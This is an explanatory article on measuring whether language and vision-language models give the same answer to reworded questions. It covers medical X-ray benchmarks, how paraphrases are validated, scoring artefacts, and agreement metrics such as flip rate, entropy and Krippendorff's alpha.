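# Consistency under paraphrase as a test of language and vision-language models

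## What it means for a model to answer consistently

Consistency under paraphrase is an AI model's tendency to give the same answer to a question however the user words it. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. The doctor can ask a model "Is there a pneumothorax?" or "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, gives the example of a model that answers "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second about the same X-ray. Even without a radiologist's reading, we can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong. Rewording a question changed the answer 3% of the time for the most consistent model tested and 37% of the time for the least consistent.

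A *paraphrase set* is a question and its rewordings, all of which should have the same correct answer. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gives the same answer to every version, whether right or wrong. A *flip* is a change of answer between the original question and one of its rewordings.

### What goes in and what comes out

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The software can be set to use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a number called the temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one.

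A vision-language model works the same way, except that an encoder first converts the image into a form the model can process alongside the text. In visual question answering, a standard task, the model receives an image and a question and gives a short answer. Many medical test sets use only yes/no questions, which makes two answers easy to compare, but researchers still have to convert free-text replies into yes or no. Sadanandan and Behzadan match keywords such as "present" and "not seen", and they drop replies like "possibly" or "cannot determine". They excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses because the software could not parse them.

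The model receives both the question and the X-ray as input. Its basic design does not ensure that the answer depends on what the X-ray shows rather than on how the question is worded, so the model has to learn this in training. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) that the training process for an earlier generation of models did not explicitly aim at consistency.

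### Five properties that are easy to confuse

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right, according to an answer key. It can stay the same even when many individual answers change. For example, a model might get 80 out of 100 questions right in their original wording and 80 right after rewording. If the two sets of 20 failures don't overlap, 40 answers have changed between right and wrong.

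Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its overall accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 percentage points, but in the worst case 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models for pathology, which answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four systems tested, but it changed the answer on 8% to 23% of items.

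*Consistency* is measured without checking whether the answers are correct. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for a given type of fact. It was perfectly consistent but was right only 23.1% of the time.

*Repeatability* means getting the same answer when the identical prompt goes in again. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that even greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, does not guarantee it, because rounding in the arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates can all alter the output. An evaluator who sees an answer change under paraphrase therefore has to rule out that it would have changed without the rewording. Some work uses "consistency" to mean repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the word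 for behaving the same way over repeated identical runs. Sadanandan and Behzadan object that the high "self-consistency" that developers report for CheXOne, a chest X-ray model, covers only repeated random sampling and no rewordings.

*Confidence* is the probability a model assigns to its answer, or the number it gives when asked how sure it is. High confidence does not guarantee that a model will answer consistently when a question is paraphrased.

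The last property is use of the *intended evidence*, the input the answer should be based on, such as an image, a document or a claim under review. An evaluator can check for it by removing or replacing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

In principle, any one of the five can occur without the other four. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a pneumothorax, and consider five toy models. All except the one in the confidence row print "50% sure" after every answer.

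| Property | A model that has it and lacks the rest |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ignores the X-ray and, on each call, answers "no" with a probability of 90%. It is right 82% of the time. |
| Consistency | Tosses a coin for each X-ray at midnight and gives that answer to every wording until the next midnight. |
| Repeatability | Answers "yes" if the question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. The two pneumothorax questions have four words and seven. |
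| Confidence | Tosses a coin on every call and prints "99% sure". |
| Use of the evidence | Answers "no" on seven calls out of ten when the air is there, and "yes" on seven out of ten when it is not. |

The midnight coin is the most contrived of these cases. A model whose answer varies from one run to the next will normally vary from one wording to the next as well, so in practice consistency requires repeatability, at least during the test. The realistic case of consistency without repeatability is a model that its provider updates overnight. Repeatability without consistency is common. Faghih and colleagues, for example, used deterministic decoding so that they could attribute changes in the answers to the wording.

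### Reliability, validity and parallel forms

People who design exams and psychological tests have worried about consistency for much longer than people who test models. Their standard American reference is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which these three professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement have published together since 1966. In measurement theory, *reliability* is the consistency of scores when a test is repeated. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. A clock that is always exactly ten minutes fast is reliable, but taking its reading as the correct time is not valid.

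One way to measure reliability is to give people the same test twice, but they remember it. Test designers therefore write *parallel forms*, two versions of a test built to the same specification and of similar difficulty, which should be interchangeable. The same people take both, and the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability. Researchers have applied this idea to language models by treating reworded prompts as the parallel forms. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) uses parallel forms to examine sensitivity to the prompt, and Lin distinguishes parallel-forms reliability from test-retest reliability, which for a language model means running the same prompt again with the same settings.

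The relation between reliability and validity has a simple mathematical form. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) works through a case in which a personality inventory has a reliability of 0.40 and the criterion, which is whatever the test should predict, is measured without error. Even if the inventory's true scores correlate perfectly with the criterion, the observed correlation cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Reliability therefore limits the validity anyone can demonstrate, though even a perfectly reliable test may have a true correlation of zero with the criterion.

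Paraphrase testing resembles parallel-forms testing less closely than the borrowed name suggests. A classical reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in scores between test takers reflects real differences rather than error. If a model answers "yes" to every X-ray under both wordings, its answers don't vary, so the correlation between the two sets is undefined. Simple percentage agreement, which paraphrase tests often report, gives the same model a perfect score of 100%.

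Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, show that a questionnaire can be reliable for language models without being valid. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and then reworded versions, which GPT-5 drafted and two of the researchers corrected. They also gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. Most models repeated their answers about as often as the people did. To compare questionnaire scores with behaviour, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving. For both sexism and racism, the models with the most biased behaviour tended to have the least biased scores.

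The study used only one behavioural task for each trait, and a different task might have agreed better with the questionnaire. Its reliability result also holds for only some changes. When the researchers kept the wording but reversed the order of the answer options, consistency fell sharply for most models, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. A model whose answers are stable under rewording may therefore not be stable under other changes that ought to be just as harmless.

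### CheckList and its two kinds of test

The other source of paraphrase testing is software engineering. It is often hard to say what a complicated program should output, but easier to say how a change in the input should affect the output. If a shopper adds a filter to a product search, for example, the list of results should not get longer. Engineers call such checks metamorphic tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought them to language processing as part of CheckList, a method and software tool for testing models without any knowledge of their internals.

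CheckList has two tests of this type. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, so the model fails if its prediction changes. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should matter and specifies which way the prediction may move. A commercial Google sentiment model often failed both. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines should not affect the sentiment, but the model failed 20.8% of these tests. It also failed 34.6% of the tests that added a phrase such as "You are lame.", which should not make a tweet more positive. These figures are from 2019 and describe a kind of system that is now less common, but the test design is still used. A paraphrase test is an invariance test that rewords the question without changing its meaning.

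From here on, *invariance* means that the answer stays the same when a change to the input should not matter, and *sensitivity* means that the answer changes when it should. Not every directional test measures sensitivity. A model that rated every tweet "neutral" would pass all the invariance tests, and it would also pass the "You are lame." test, which a model fails only if its rating moves in the wrong direction. To catch such a model, a test has to require a different answer, as some CheckList tests do. In one, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and the tester replaces England with Turkey in only one of them. A model that calls every pair a duplicate fails this test.

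### Why a steady answer came to count as a good sign

Consistency checks are appealing partly because they require only a set of questions and a way to reword them. Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, which in medicine means paying experts. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that their invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled data because they only compare a model's predictions with one another. Consistency checks also catch failures that accuracy hides, as the pathology results show.

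If two wordings have the same correct answer and a model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong, whatever the truth about the patient. Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of two clinicians who ask equivalent questions and get opposite replies, so neither can rely on the system. Faghih and colleagues add that conflicting answers give reason to suspect that a model is responding to surface features of the text and has not captured what the question means.

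Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) argue in *Consistent but Dangerous* that consistency is an unsound proxy for reliability. They write that developers and evaluators of medical vision-language models increasingly use it this way. They give the example of a radiology assistant that answers "yes" to both "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) and "Can pleural effusion be identified?", whichever X-ray it receives. Its answer never flips, and if most X-rays in the test set show an effusion, its accuracy looks respectable too. In their tests, answers that stayed the same under every wording and also without the image tended to come with high confidence, so confidence did not help identify them.

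A model that gives the same answer to both phrasings may have detected the fluid and treated the phrasings as one question. It could equally be defaulting to "yes" for questions of this sort. Either behavior would produce identical answers, so consistency alone does not show which one occurred.

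## When two wordings ask the same question

A flip proves that a model made a mistake only if both wordings have the same correct answer. If the rewording changed the question, the model may have been right both times. Researchers use several standards to decide whether two wordings ask the same question, and the looser the standard, the weaker a flip is as evidence of a mistake.

### Standards of equivalence

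By the strictest standard, two sentences are synonymous only if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, and few natural rewordings pass. Elazar and colleagues pair "Seinfeld originally aired on" with "Seinfeld premiered on", but a series can premiere at a film festival before any channel airs it. They accept the pair because they require only *quasi-paraphrases*, a term from the linguists Bhagat and Hovy for sentences with roughly the same meaning. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 types of fact, which experts collected and corrected by hand. In a check of 156 pairs, graduate students agreed 95.5% of the time that the pairs were paraphrases. The researchers had asked them to reconsider answers that differed from the researchers' own, which probably raised the figure.

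Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, loosen the requirement further. In many of their problems, a model reads about a situation and decides whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A *label-preserving paraphrase* of that fact must leave the correct answer unchanged, contradict nothing in the context and fit the same situation. For example, a man is standing at a supermarket till, the hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the new fact is that he got a discount. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" is an acceptable paraphrase, even though the original mentioned neither a coupon nor a percentage. But the researchers rejected a rewording that had two skateboarders waxing their boards instead of adjusting their wheels.

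PSF-Med, the chest X-ray benchmark, uses two-way clinical entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Sadanandan and Behzadan apply this in both directions: they keep a pair of yes/no questions only if both would have the same answer for every possible chest X-ray. If Y(q) is the set of X-rays for which the correct answer to question q is "yes", then q and its rewording q′ are equivalent when

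Y(q) = Y(q′)

This is much stricter than comparing the correct answers for a single image. On an X-ray with a large pneumothorax, the correct answer to both "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is anything abnormal?" is "yes". On an X-ray that shows only pneumonia, the correct answers are "no" and "yes", so the two wordings don't ask the same question.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule for maths and general-knowledge questions. A rewording passes if a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. This allows some drastic changes. One example turns a word problem about buying apples and oranges into a list of variables and the formula for the total cost. The correct answer is still $22, but the model no longer has to work out what to calculate.

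### Making the paraphrases and checking them

Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-4 write five or six rewordings of each of the 26,850 questions in PSF-Med. They told it to keep the clinical meaning while swapping synonyms, restructuring the sentence, or changing how the question framed presence and absence. They also let it vary the question's scope or specificity, which can alter the meaning.

The researchers describe two automatic screens. The first uses a medical language model to convert each question into a vector, and keeps a pair only if the two vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. They chose this threshold after inspecting 100 pairs by hand. The second discards a pair if only one of the questions contains a phrase such as "rule out" or "no evidence of". A model that answers "yes" to "Is there X?" and "no" to "Can X be ruled out?" is consistent, but a program that compares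 only the words "yes" and "no" would count a flip.

GPT-5-mini then judged each pair against a rubric with ten categories, and 92,856 rewordings passed. To check these judgments, the researchers gave 500 pairs to Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different developer, which agreed on 458 (91.6%). Two language models can make the same mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that formal human adjudication would have strengthened the validation. The two models also disagreed on 8.4% of pairs, which is more than the 3% flip rate of the most consistent model tested, so judging errors could substantially affect the results for the most consistent models.

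The judge rejected 93.3% of the "negation pattern" rewordings, which the researchers moved into a separate adversarial set. Yet the pairs they kept still include 16,714 labeled as negation patterns. If those were the remaining 6.7%, GPT-4 must have written about 249,000 negation patterns, but six rewordings of every question in the benchmark would total only about 161,000 across all types. Unless the researchers started with far more questions than they kept, the label probably covers real negations ("Is X absent?") in one set and milder changes of framing in the other.

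Faghih and colleagues, who tested language models on factual and mathematical questions, built their sets in a similar way but added a check by people:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, with a cue to change either its structure (reorder the clauses, say) or its tone (formal, casual, polite).
2. A filter counts the words that the two versions share and divides by the length of the shorter one. It drops the rewording if the result is 0.8 or more. "What year was the bridge opened in?" shares all seven words with "In what year was the bridge opened?", so it scores 1.0 and fails. "When did the bridge open?" shares two of its five words, scores 0.4 and passes.
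3. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as judge, answers "yes" or "no" to whether the two versions are interchangeable.
4. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment checks that each version entails the other, with a threshold of 0.75.
5. Five people look at about 1,250 pairs and decide whether both versions ask exactly the same thing. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

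The word-overlap filter does the opposite of PSF-Med's similarity screen by removing rewordings that are too close to the original. This makes the test harder, but it also makes changes in meaning more likely. For instance, "When did the bridge open?" can be answered with a full date, while the original question was only about the year.

Even when agreement is 92% to 98%, bad paraphrases are overrepresented among the flips, the cases where a model changes its answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewordings change the question, and a good model correctly changes its answer on 40 of them. Suppose it also flips on 2% of the 950 sound rewordings, which is 19. Then about two thirds of its 59 flips are correct, even though 95% of the pairs are sound.

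Faghih and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They repeated the analysis on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using only the rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. This raised the agreement with people from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The table gives the share of problems on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings.

| Model | One judge | Two judges |
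|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. This holds for the weaker models, but for GPT-4.1-mini the stricter filter removed half of the measured instability. The exact ratio means little, because the numbers are small (2.66% is about 26 problems) and the stricter sets also had slightly fewer rewordings each. But the better the model, the more its score depends on the quality of the paraphrases, and today's models are much better than GPT-4.1-mini.

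Automatic filters also work better for some rewordings than for others. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had people rate 4,452 paraphrases written by language models, then tested how well software could reproduce the ratings. Among the paraphrases the software accepted, human raters agreed on 93% of changes to a more formal style but only 43% of changes between active and passive voice. Not all of the paraphrases they rejected changed the meaning, because a paraphrase also had to sound natural and make only the requested change. But the language models often added unintended synonyms or dropped relevant content when switching the voice. Faghih and colleagues list a change of voice among their cues.

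Having people write the paraphrases avoids some of this but takes more work. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 paraphrases from crowdworkers, and one of the researchers checked every one after the team found entailment models too strict for the job. They also generated 7,295 valid paraphrases by machine. On three of their four datasets, a RoBERTa model (an older type of language model) was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases, which stayed closer to the originals in vocabulary and syntax. Tests that use only machine-written paraphrases may therefore make models look more consistent than they would be with real users.

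### Changes of framing and changes of vocabulary

In PSF-Med, the answer changes in 6% to 8% of cases when the rewording only swaps a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly". It changes in 10% to 15% of cases when the sentence is restructured, and in 25% to 35% for what Sadanandan and Behzadan call negation-adjacent rewordings, which change "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?". They say that these rewordings "genuinely preserve meaning" and count the changed answers as failures.

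PSF-Med's own rule requires the wordings to have the same answer for every possible X-ray, and I doubt that they do for borderline images. Suppose an image has a faint line that might be the edge of a partly collapsed lung or a fold of skin. A careful radiologist could say "yes" to "Is there any sign of a pneumothorax?" and "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?", because the questions set different thresholds. "Can X be identified?" is also a different question from "Is there X?", because a patient can have a small pneumothorax that doesn't show up on an X-ray.

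The difference in wording can justify a flip in only one direction. If a model answers that there is no pneumothorax but some sign of one, its answers may reflect a real difference between the questions. Answering that there is a pneumothorax but no sign of one on the image is a contradiction, whatever thresholds the model uses. Counting the flips in each direction would therefore separate the defensible ones from the contradictions.

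Some of the flips that Sadanandan and Behzadan print are indefensible. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, answered "yes" to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" and "no" to "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?" about the same image. If an enlarged heart is visible, there is evidence of an enlarged outline. The researchers trace such flips partly to tone. They found a component of the model's internal activity that is strong for formal questions and weak for casual ones, and the model leaned towards "no" when this component was strong. It measured 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it does not just respond to the word "evidence". A doctor's tone doesn't affect what an X-ray shows, so flips of this kind are model faults. But in two of the five printed examples, the answers go the other way. In one, the model denied that the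 lung was hyperinflated and then agreed that the X-ray showed signs of hyperinflation. A careful reader might give the same answers.

Swapping in a synonym is less likely than other rewording to change what a question asks, but it still can. One published example of a flipped answer treats "collapsed lung" as another name for pneumothorax, and another treats "lung collapse" as another name for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. These are different conditions. If an X-ray shows atelectasis without pneumothorax, "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Is there a collapsed lung?" might both be fair answers. The standard example of a contradiction therefore depends on taking "collapsed lung" in its everyday sense, as pneumothorax.

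Thakur and colleagues measured 32 types of rewording across eight models. The models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when whitespace was added, which cannot change the meaning of an ordinary sentence, and 48.9% when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions. The most damaging types were largely the same across models, and the researchers infer that fragility depends on the rewording rather than the model. The pattern may also arise because some types more often change the problem itself. In the example they print, the task is to find the total thickness of four books, and the original wording includes the measurements. The excerpt from the broken-up version contains only the questions, and the model Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to answer, which was correct if the full version also omitted the measurements.

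### Flips that come from the scoring

Even when two questions ask the same thing, the scoring software can misclassify a reply and record a flip that never happened. For example, "Yes, there is no pneumothorax" contains both a "yes" and a "no". Sadanandan and Behzadan exclude such replies, and in one of their tables exclusions reach 14.6% for one model on one dataset. Changes of framing, the most interesting rewordings, led to more exclusions (6.8%) than synonym swaps did (4.2%).

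The way an evaluator scores unreadable replies can decide the result. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports an extreme case from fact-checking. One model checked 717 claims that had been edited from true to false, and the software could read only 175 of its replies. The model's accuracy was 73.71% on those 175, but 17.99% if every unreadable reply counted as an error. The effect is usually smaller. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether other models' responses are harmful, and measures how far the results move when the judge's instructions change. They moved by an average of 11.5 percentage points when the researchers left out unreadable verdicts, and 13.7 when they counted them as "harmful". For GPT-4.1, whose results moved least, counting them as harmful raised the figure from 2.1 points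 to 5.5. As with bad paraphrases, errors from unreadable replies matter most where the true variation is small.

Rewording a prompt can change the format of the reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small language models tasks that called for a bare label or a single choice, and then reworded the prompts. Only about 22% of the replies to the reworded prompts contained the correct label. The models often replied in conversational prose, which exact matching marks as wrong even when the answer is right. Failing to use the requested format is a fault if another program has to read the output, but it is a different fault from changing the answer.

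In many multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write a reply. Evaluators compute the probability it assigns to each option and take the highest as its answer, which is called log-likelihood scoring. This creates another problem, because an option's probability depends on its wording as well as its truth. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) therefore scores each option by its best paraphrase, which narrowed the gaps between models' scores in different languages.

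Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods like these. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the traditional methods, log-likelihood or fixed extraction rules, and then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on the MATH benchmark, where the traditional rules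 already recognise equivalent expressions.

Three students then marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.92 overall and lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. The case against log-likelihood scoring and rigid matching is therefore strong, and it casts doubt on many older claims about prompt sensitivity.

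It does much less to explain away flips under paraphrase. The 12 templates change the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but on the multiple-choice tests they keep the question word for word the same. The headline figures also measure overall accuracy, which can stay the same when individual answers flip.

The students' marks make it possible to look at individual questions, and there the picture is less comfortable. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it was 52%. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved, 7 of the 50 sampled questions still changed between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. I read them as the opposite, since people did the marking and no rigid rule can be responsible.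 (The paper also says that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge had a range of 0.17. With 12 templates, that would require a standard deviation of at least 0.035, seven times the one reported, so it is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

Flips also persist in studies that reword the question and score the answers by meaning. For their two factual datasets, Faghih and colleagues had four judge models label every answer and accepted a label only if at least three judges, including the two stronger ones, agreed. Some models still gave conflicting results on more than 40% of the questions in each dataset.

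But a judge is a language model, so its verdicts can depend on wording too. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items when its instructions are reworded. A judge also changes some verdicts when the instructions are identical, and an evaluator has to separate this noise from the effect of wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats stable verdicts under reworded instructions as a basic requirement for a judge, and tests six families of models against it. Faghih and colleagues kept the judges' instructions the same for every rewording of a question, which removes one source of false flips but not the noise.

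Thakur and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. In their main setup, 45.9% of questions on average went from right to wrong under at least one rewording. When they kept the model that wrote the rewordings but replaced the models that validated them and scored the answers, the figure fell to 36.2%. Replacing the writing model as well lowered it by only another 1.7 points. They did not compare any of these models with human judges, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

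## Ways of scoring agreement across wordings

After testing, an evaluator has a grid of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each wording, and has to reduce it to a number. There are several common ways to do this, and the choice can change which of two models appears more consistent.

An invented example shows how the scoring methods differ. Two models must name the language of each of four sentences. The evaluator words the question in five ways ("What language is this?", "Which language is the sentence written in?" and so on), and the first is the original wording. Each sentence, together with the five wordings of the question, is one paraphrase set.

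| Correct answer | Model 1, original | Model 1, four rewordings | Model 2, original | Model 2, four rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | Swedish | Swedish ×4 | Danish | Swedish ×4 |
| Danish | Norwegian | Norwegian ×4 | Swedish | Danish ×4 |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | Norwegian ×2, Danish ×2 | Danish | Danish ×4 |
| Faroese | Icelandic | Icelandic, Danish ×2, Norwegian | Danish | Danish ×4 |

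Model 1 is always right about Swedish, always gives the same wrong answer about Danish, is sometimes right about Norwegian, and gives various wrong answers about Faroese. Model 2 answers "Danish" 15 times out of 20. Each model gives 8 correct answers, so both have an accuracy of 40% across all wordings.

### Comparing the answers with each other

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A set of n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five wordings make ten. If nₐ is the number of wordings that get answer a, and Σ adds up over the different answers, then

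pairwise agreement = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

On the Norwegian sentence, Model 1 answers "Norwegian" three times, which makes three matching pairs, and "Danish" twice, which makes one. Four of the 10 pairs match, so the score is 0.40. The Faroese sentence scores 0.20 and the other two score 1, so Model 1 averages 0.65 across the four sentences. Model 2 averages 0.80.

Faghih and colleagues report a close relative, the probability that two wordings drawn at random get different answers:

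mismatch = 1 − Σ pₐ²

Here pₐ is the share of wordings that get answer a. The formula also pairs each wording with itself, and these pairs always agree, so the mismatch is lower than if only distinct pairs were counted. Model 1's mismatch on the Norwegian sentence is 0.48, although 0.60 of the distinct pairs disagree. With only two wordings, the formula halves the disagreement, so results from the two methods are not comparable when the sets are small.

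A simpler measure is the *share of the most common answer*, the largest nₐ divided by n. Model 1 scores 0.60 on the Norwegian sentence, 0.40 on the Faroese one and 0.75 on average, and Model 2 averages 0.90. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) used this measure on four families of language models in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. The average was 0.913 when they paraphrased the instruction and 0.407 when they changed the order of the answer options. These scores need to be compared with the lowest possible score. With four options, the share is always at least 0.25, and with five wordings of a yes/no question, the lowest possible share is 0.60.

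The share of the most common answer also ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Suppose ten wordings of one question produce two answers, five times each, and ten wordings of another produce one answer six times and four others once each. The second question has the higher share (0.60 against 0.50), but the first has the higher pairwise agreement (0.44 against 0.33).

*Entropy* takes the whole distribution into account. It is zero when every wording gets the same answer and rises as the answers spread out:

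H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ / log k

Dividing by log k puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If k is the number of wordings, as in the figures below, H is 1 when all the answers differ. Model 1 scores 0.42 on the Norwegian sentence, 0.66 on the Faroese one and 0.27 on average. Model 2 averages 0.16, so it is again more consistent.

In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) divide the entropy of a model's answers by log k, where k is the number of possible answers. For a yes/no question with five wordings, a three-to-two split scores 0.97 this way, but 0.42 if k is the number of wordings. They call this normalized entropy "sensitivity" and point out that it needs no answer key. They use "consistency" for how similar a model's answers are on two different items that have the same correct answer.

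In one test, Llama 3 70B sorted scientific abstracts into seven fields under 30 wordings of the instructions. The entropy of its answers across wordings was only 0.043, meaning that it kept the same answer for most of them. Its F1 score, which is close to accuracy in a task like this, was 0.627, so it was still wrong on more than a third of the abstracts.

A model can also come close to changing its answer without doing so, and none of these measures would register it. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore compare probabilities. For each pair of wordings, they take the model's reply to one and calculate how much its probability changes under the other:

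|log (probability under the other wording / probability under its own)| / length of the reply in tokens

One measure takes the size of the change in an answer's log probability between two wordings and averages it over all ordered pairs in the set. If rewording lowers the probability of a one-token "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same but the change is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer in full. Whether a change the user never sees should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test, but it is a useful warning that a slightly different question might change the answer.

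### Comparing each rewording with the original

The *per-paraphrase flip rate* is the share of original-and-rewording pairs in which the answer changes. The example has four sentences with four such pairs each, or 16 pairs in total. Model 1 flips on two pairs for the Norwegian sentence and three for the Faroese one, which is 5 out of 16, or 31%. Model 2 flips on 8 out of 16, or 50%.

Model 2 looks worse here only because its inconsistent answers happen to be on the original wording. With any of the other four wordings as the original, it would flip on two pairs out of 16, or 12.5%. The average over all five choices is 20%, the same as its pairwise disagreement. In general, pairwise disagreement equals the average flip rate when the evaluator picks the original at random.

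On 500 chest X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared their flip rate, which checks each paraphrase against a fixed original, with the share of all pairs of wordings that get different answers. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order. The researchers kept the flip rate because hospitals often have a standard question in their protocols. This is a good reason if the original in the test is that standard question, but pairwise agreement is fairer if the original is just the version that someone wrote first.

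"Flip rate" can mean two different quantities. Sadanandan and Behzadan define it as the share of questions on which at least one rewording changes the answer (the *any-flip rate*), but they label the figures in their main results table, which run from 3% to 37%, as per-paraphrase rates. The any-flip rate is usually higher, and it grows with the number of rewordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with the same answer across all wordings fell steadily with each wording added, whether the count began at the start or the end of the list.

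### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model ignores the question and answers "no" at random 95% of the time. Two of its answers will match in about 90% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), although the wording, the image and everything else are irrelevant to them. Chance-corrected measures compare the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that random shuffling of the same answers would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between people who label texts, is

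α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. To apply it to paraphrases, the evaluator treats each wording as a separate rater.

In the example, 35% of Model 1's pairs disagree. Two answers picked at random from all 20 would differ 72% of the time, so α is 1 − 0.35/0.72, or 0.51. Only 20% of Model 2's pairs disagree, but its answer is "Danish" so often that two random answers would differ just 39% of the time, so its α is 0.49. The correction removes Model 2's 15-point lead in pairwise agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) applies to repeated runs of the same model, estimates chance agreement slightly differently and gives 0.49 for Model 1 and 0.47 for Model 2.

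Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, used alpha in this way on 12 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a senator's tweet is populist. An older language model reworded the prompts, more and more loosely as the researchers raised its temperature, and GPT-3.5 labelled up to 500 texts under each version. The researchers treated an alpha of 0.8 as a rough threshold for good agreement. On seven tasks, alpha dropped below 0.8 or fluctuated considerably even while the rewordings were still fairly close to the original. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt mostly agreed well, so random variation between runs explains little of this instability.

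Part of the instability came from badly formatted replies. Removing these replies made agreement high and nearly constant on the two tasks where the model sorted survey answers by political issue. It did little to improve agreement on a task where the model predicted people's votes from profiles without any political information.

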